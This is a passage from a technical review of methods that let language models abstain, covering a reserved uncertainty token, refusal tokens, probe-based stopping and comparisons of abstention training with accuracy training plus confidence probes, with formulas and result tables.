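λ = ½ × (1 − p_y / p_max)

and leaves the remaining 1 − λ on the correct token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the favourite has 0.4, the reserved token's share is 0.375. When the model's top choice is correct, λ is zero and the loss adds a penalty, −log(1 − p_r), for any probability on the reserved token.

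Cohen and colleagues call λ an uncertainty factor, but it doesn't measure how unsure the model is. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the model is very unsure, yet λ is zero whichever of them comes next. λ is close to its maximum of ½ when the model is confident and wrong.

The cap of ½ keeps the reserved token's target from exceeding the correct token's on any one example, but the reserved token can still have the highest average target. Suppose one continuation has a true probability of 0.2 and 80 others have 0.01 each. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the reserved token's target averages 0.38. With λ held at those values and the penalty included, the loss is smallest when the reserved token has a probability of about 0.32 and the most likely continuation has 0.22. Training also sharpens the remaining probabilities. If the reserved token is removed and the rest are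 rescaled to sum to 1, the most likely continuation has a probability of 0.22/0.68, or 0.32, instead of the true 0.2.

In the main test, Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, completed factual sentences from five sets. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy on answered inputs, then net accuracy, both in percent. The threshold applies to the probability of the first answer token. Semantic entropy samples several answers and declines if too few agree in meaning.

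| Test | Original model, no abstention | Threshold | Semantic entropy | Reserved token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 48.1 | 60.0, 40.0 | 70.1, 38.9 | 71.1, 40.6 |
| T-REx | 71.2 | 80.4, 63.5 | 88.0, 65.4 | 88.5, 65.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 64.4, 33.5 | 70.2, 44.5 | 72.0, 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 70.4, 41.1 | 68.5, 52.5 | 72.5, 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.6, 20.6 | 68.7, 20.4 | 78.1, 20.5 |

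The reserved token was more accurate than the threshold on answered inputs in all five tests, and its net accuracy was higher in all but PopQA, where it was 0.1 points lower. Its lead over semantic entropy was small except on PopQA, though semantic entropy needs several generated answers per question. The figures imply that coverage ranged from 26% (PopQA) to 74% (T-REx). On PopQA the model lost 15 of its 35.5 points of net accuracy, although the paper describes the loss of knowledge as small.

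On TriviaQA, the tuned model declined 28% of the questions with no loss of net accuracy. If declining were the only change, the original model must have gotten every declined question wrong. More likely, the tuned model also correctly answered some questions that the original had missed. Training the original on the same text with ordinary cross-entropy barely changed its accuracy, so the extra text doesn't explain the gain.

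As with the gambler's loss, the network could collapse into abstaining on everything, and the cap and the penalty were meant to prevent this. The two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, failed in another way. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and its gradients very large. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. Mistral's other abilities declined only slightly. On three summarization tests, its score for overlap with reference summaries fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points when the researchers ignored the new token during generation.

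### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), every training response begins with one of two new tokens, meaning "refuse" or "respond". The "refuse" token is for requests that the model should refuse, such as unsafe requests or questions with a false premise. At test time, the system emits the "refuse" token if its probability exceeds a threshold, and the rest of the response is then usually a refusal.

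This design works more like a separate rejection head, even though both tokens are in the vocabulary softmax. After training, almost all the probability at the first position goes to the two new tokens, so the probability of refusing is roughly a sigmoid of the difference between their logits. The words of a possible answer come later, so their probabilities don't affect the refusal. The decision can depend on the model's confidence in its answer only as far as the model's features predict that confidence in advance.

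Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on general conversations, about 10,000 refusals and, in some runs, about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which look like requests the model should refuse but should be answered. The test set had 1,000 requests the model should refuse and 379 it should answer. F1 combines precision and recall for refusals, and a model that refused everything would score 0.84.

| Training data | Reserved tokens | F1 | Wrongly refused | Average on general tests |
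|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | No | 0.900 | 31.8% | 61.5% |
| Refusals | Yes | 0.914 | 32.9% | 61.0% |
| Refusals and contrast | No | 0.918 | 18.2% | 61.6% |
| Refusals and contrast | Yes | 0.940 | 13.3% | 62.0% |

The tokens improved F1 in both cases, even without a set threshold, and changed the average score on general knowledge and reasoning tests by at most half a point. But contrast examples did far more than the tokens to prevent false refusals.

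Lowering the threshold T to 0.1 raised the share of wrongly refused requests from 13.3% to 22.8% and left F1 almost unchanged. Another version used a separate refusal token for each of five categories, so T could be set for each one. Setting it to 0.1 for only the two categories with the lowest refusal rates raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, with almost no increase in false refusals. The researchers chose those thresholds on the test requests, so the gain would probably be smaller on new requests.

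The model's response does not always match the token. After a "refuse" token, the model answered in 29 of 1,048 cases, often with a disclaimer that it has no personal opinions. After a "respond" token, it refused in 46 of 323 cases.

### A probe in place of the token

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also starts from an abstain token, but its working system uses a separate head. In the theory, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value between 0 and 1 for the abstain token. The model should stop as soon as its chance of eventually being right falls below the abstain reward. This is Chow's rule, with an abstain reward of 1 − c, applied after every token.

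A small network of about 10,000 parameters, trained on the language model's internal features, estimates that chance. The language model doesn't have to be trained to output an abstain token, and changing the reward only moves a threshold. On difficult mathematics problems, Phi-3 was 16% accurate without abstention. When the system declined 90% of its attempts, accuracy on the rest was 64%, compared with 34% for the baselines. Stopping early also saves computation on failed attempts, which a threshold applied to finished answers can't do.

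### Better answers or better abstentions?

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether models trained to abstain make better decisions about when to do so. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and gave the models no reference material.

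Their main example of abstention training is TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with the untrained starting model, withholding that model's least confident answers until both systems had the same coverage c. If r₀ is the starting model's error rate, the selective error is

r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c.

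G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, both systems answered 72.7% of the questions. Out of every 1,000 questions, the starting model would get about 398 wrong. Withholding answers by semantic entropy removes 237 of these mistakes and leaves 161, for a selective error of 22.1%. TruthRL's abstentions remove 235, but its training also corrects a net 45 answers, so 118 mistakes remain and the selective error is 16.2%.

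The averages over all nine combinations of model and question set show the same pattern, in percent:

| System | G_ans | G_dis |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1 | 84.3 |
| Starting model, answer probability | 0.0 | 59.5 |
| Starting model, asked whether its answer is true | 0.0 | 74.8 |
| Starting model, semantic entropy | 0.0 | 84.6 |

TruthRL was much better at selecting questions to decline than a threshold on answer probability, but no better than semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, as Feng and colleagues had found for image classifiers. One weakness of the measure, G_dis, is that it scores TruthRL's abstentions using the starting model's mistakes. The trained model might have answered some of those questions correctly, but we can't check because it gave no answer.

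If the advantage comes from better answering, ordinary accuracy training should provide it too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for right answers only and then applied a confidence score. The best confidence score overall came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal features whether an answer is right. The next table compares accuracy training plus a probe with three kinds of abstention training, giving average selective error in percent at each method's own coverage.

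| Abstention training | Its own error | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the starting model with a probe. The accuracy-trained model's lead over TruthRL is less secure. Its average error was 1.5 points lower across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, but that lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL's average error was 0.3 points lower. The researchers also tested TruthRL with a probe on Qwen3-8B, and at low coverage this sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model. Learning to abstain may therefore have some value that the averages don't show.

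Coverage was also hard to control through training. Raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, coverage was nearly complete at a reward of −1 and dropped abruptly at −0.9.

These models have no reserved token and abstain in ordinary words, such as "I don't know" or "I am unsure", so the study doesn't test whether a token's probability would rank questions better than a probe or semantic entropy. The study's objection to fixed coverage doesn't apply if the system can threshold the token's probability, as Jain and colleagues do. Given the TriviaQA result, the study's finding about better answers could apply to the "I don't know" token, but Cohen and colleagues used the confidence threshold and semantic entropy only on the original Mistral, not on the tuned model.
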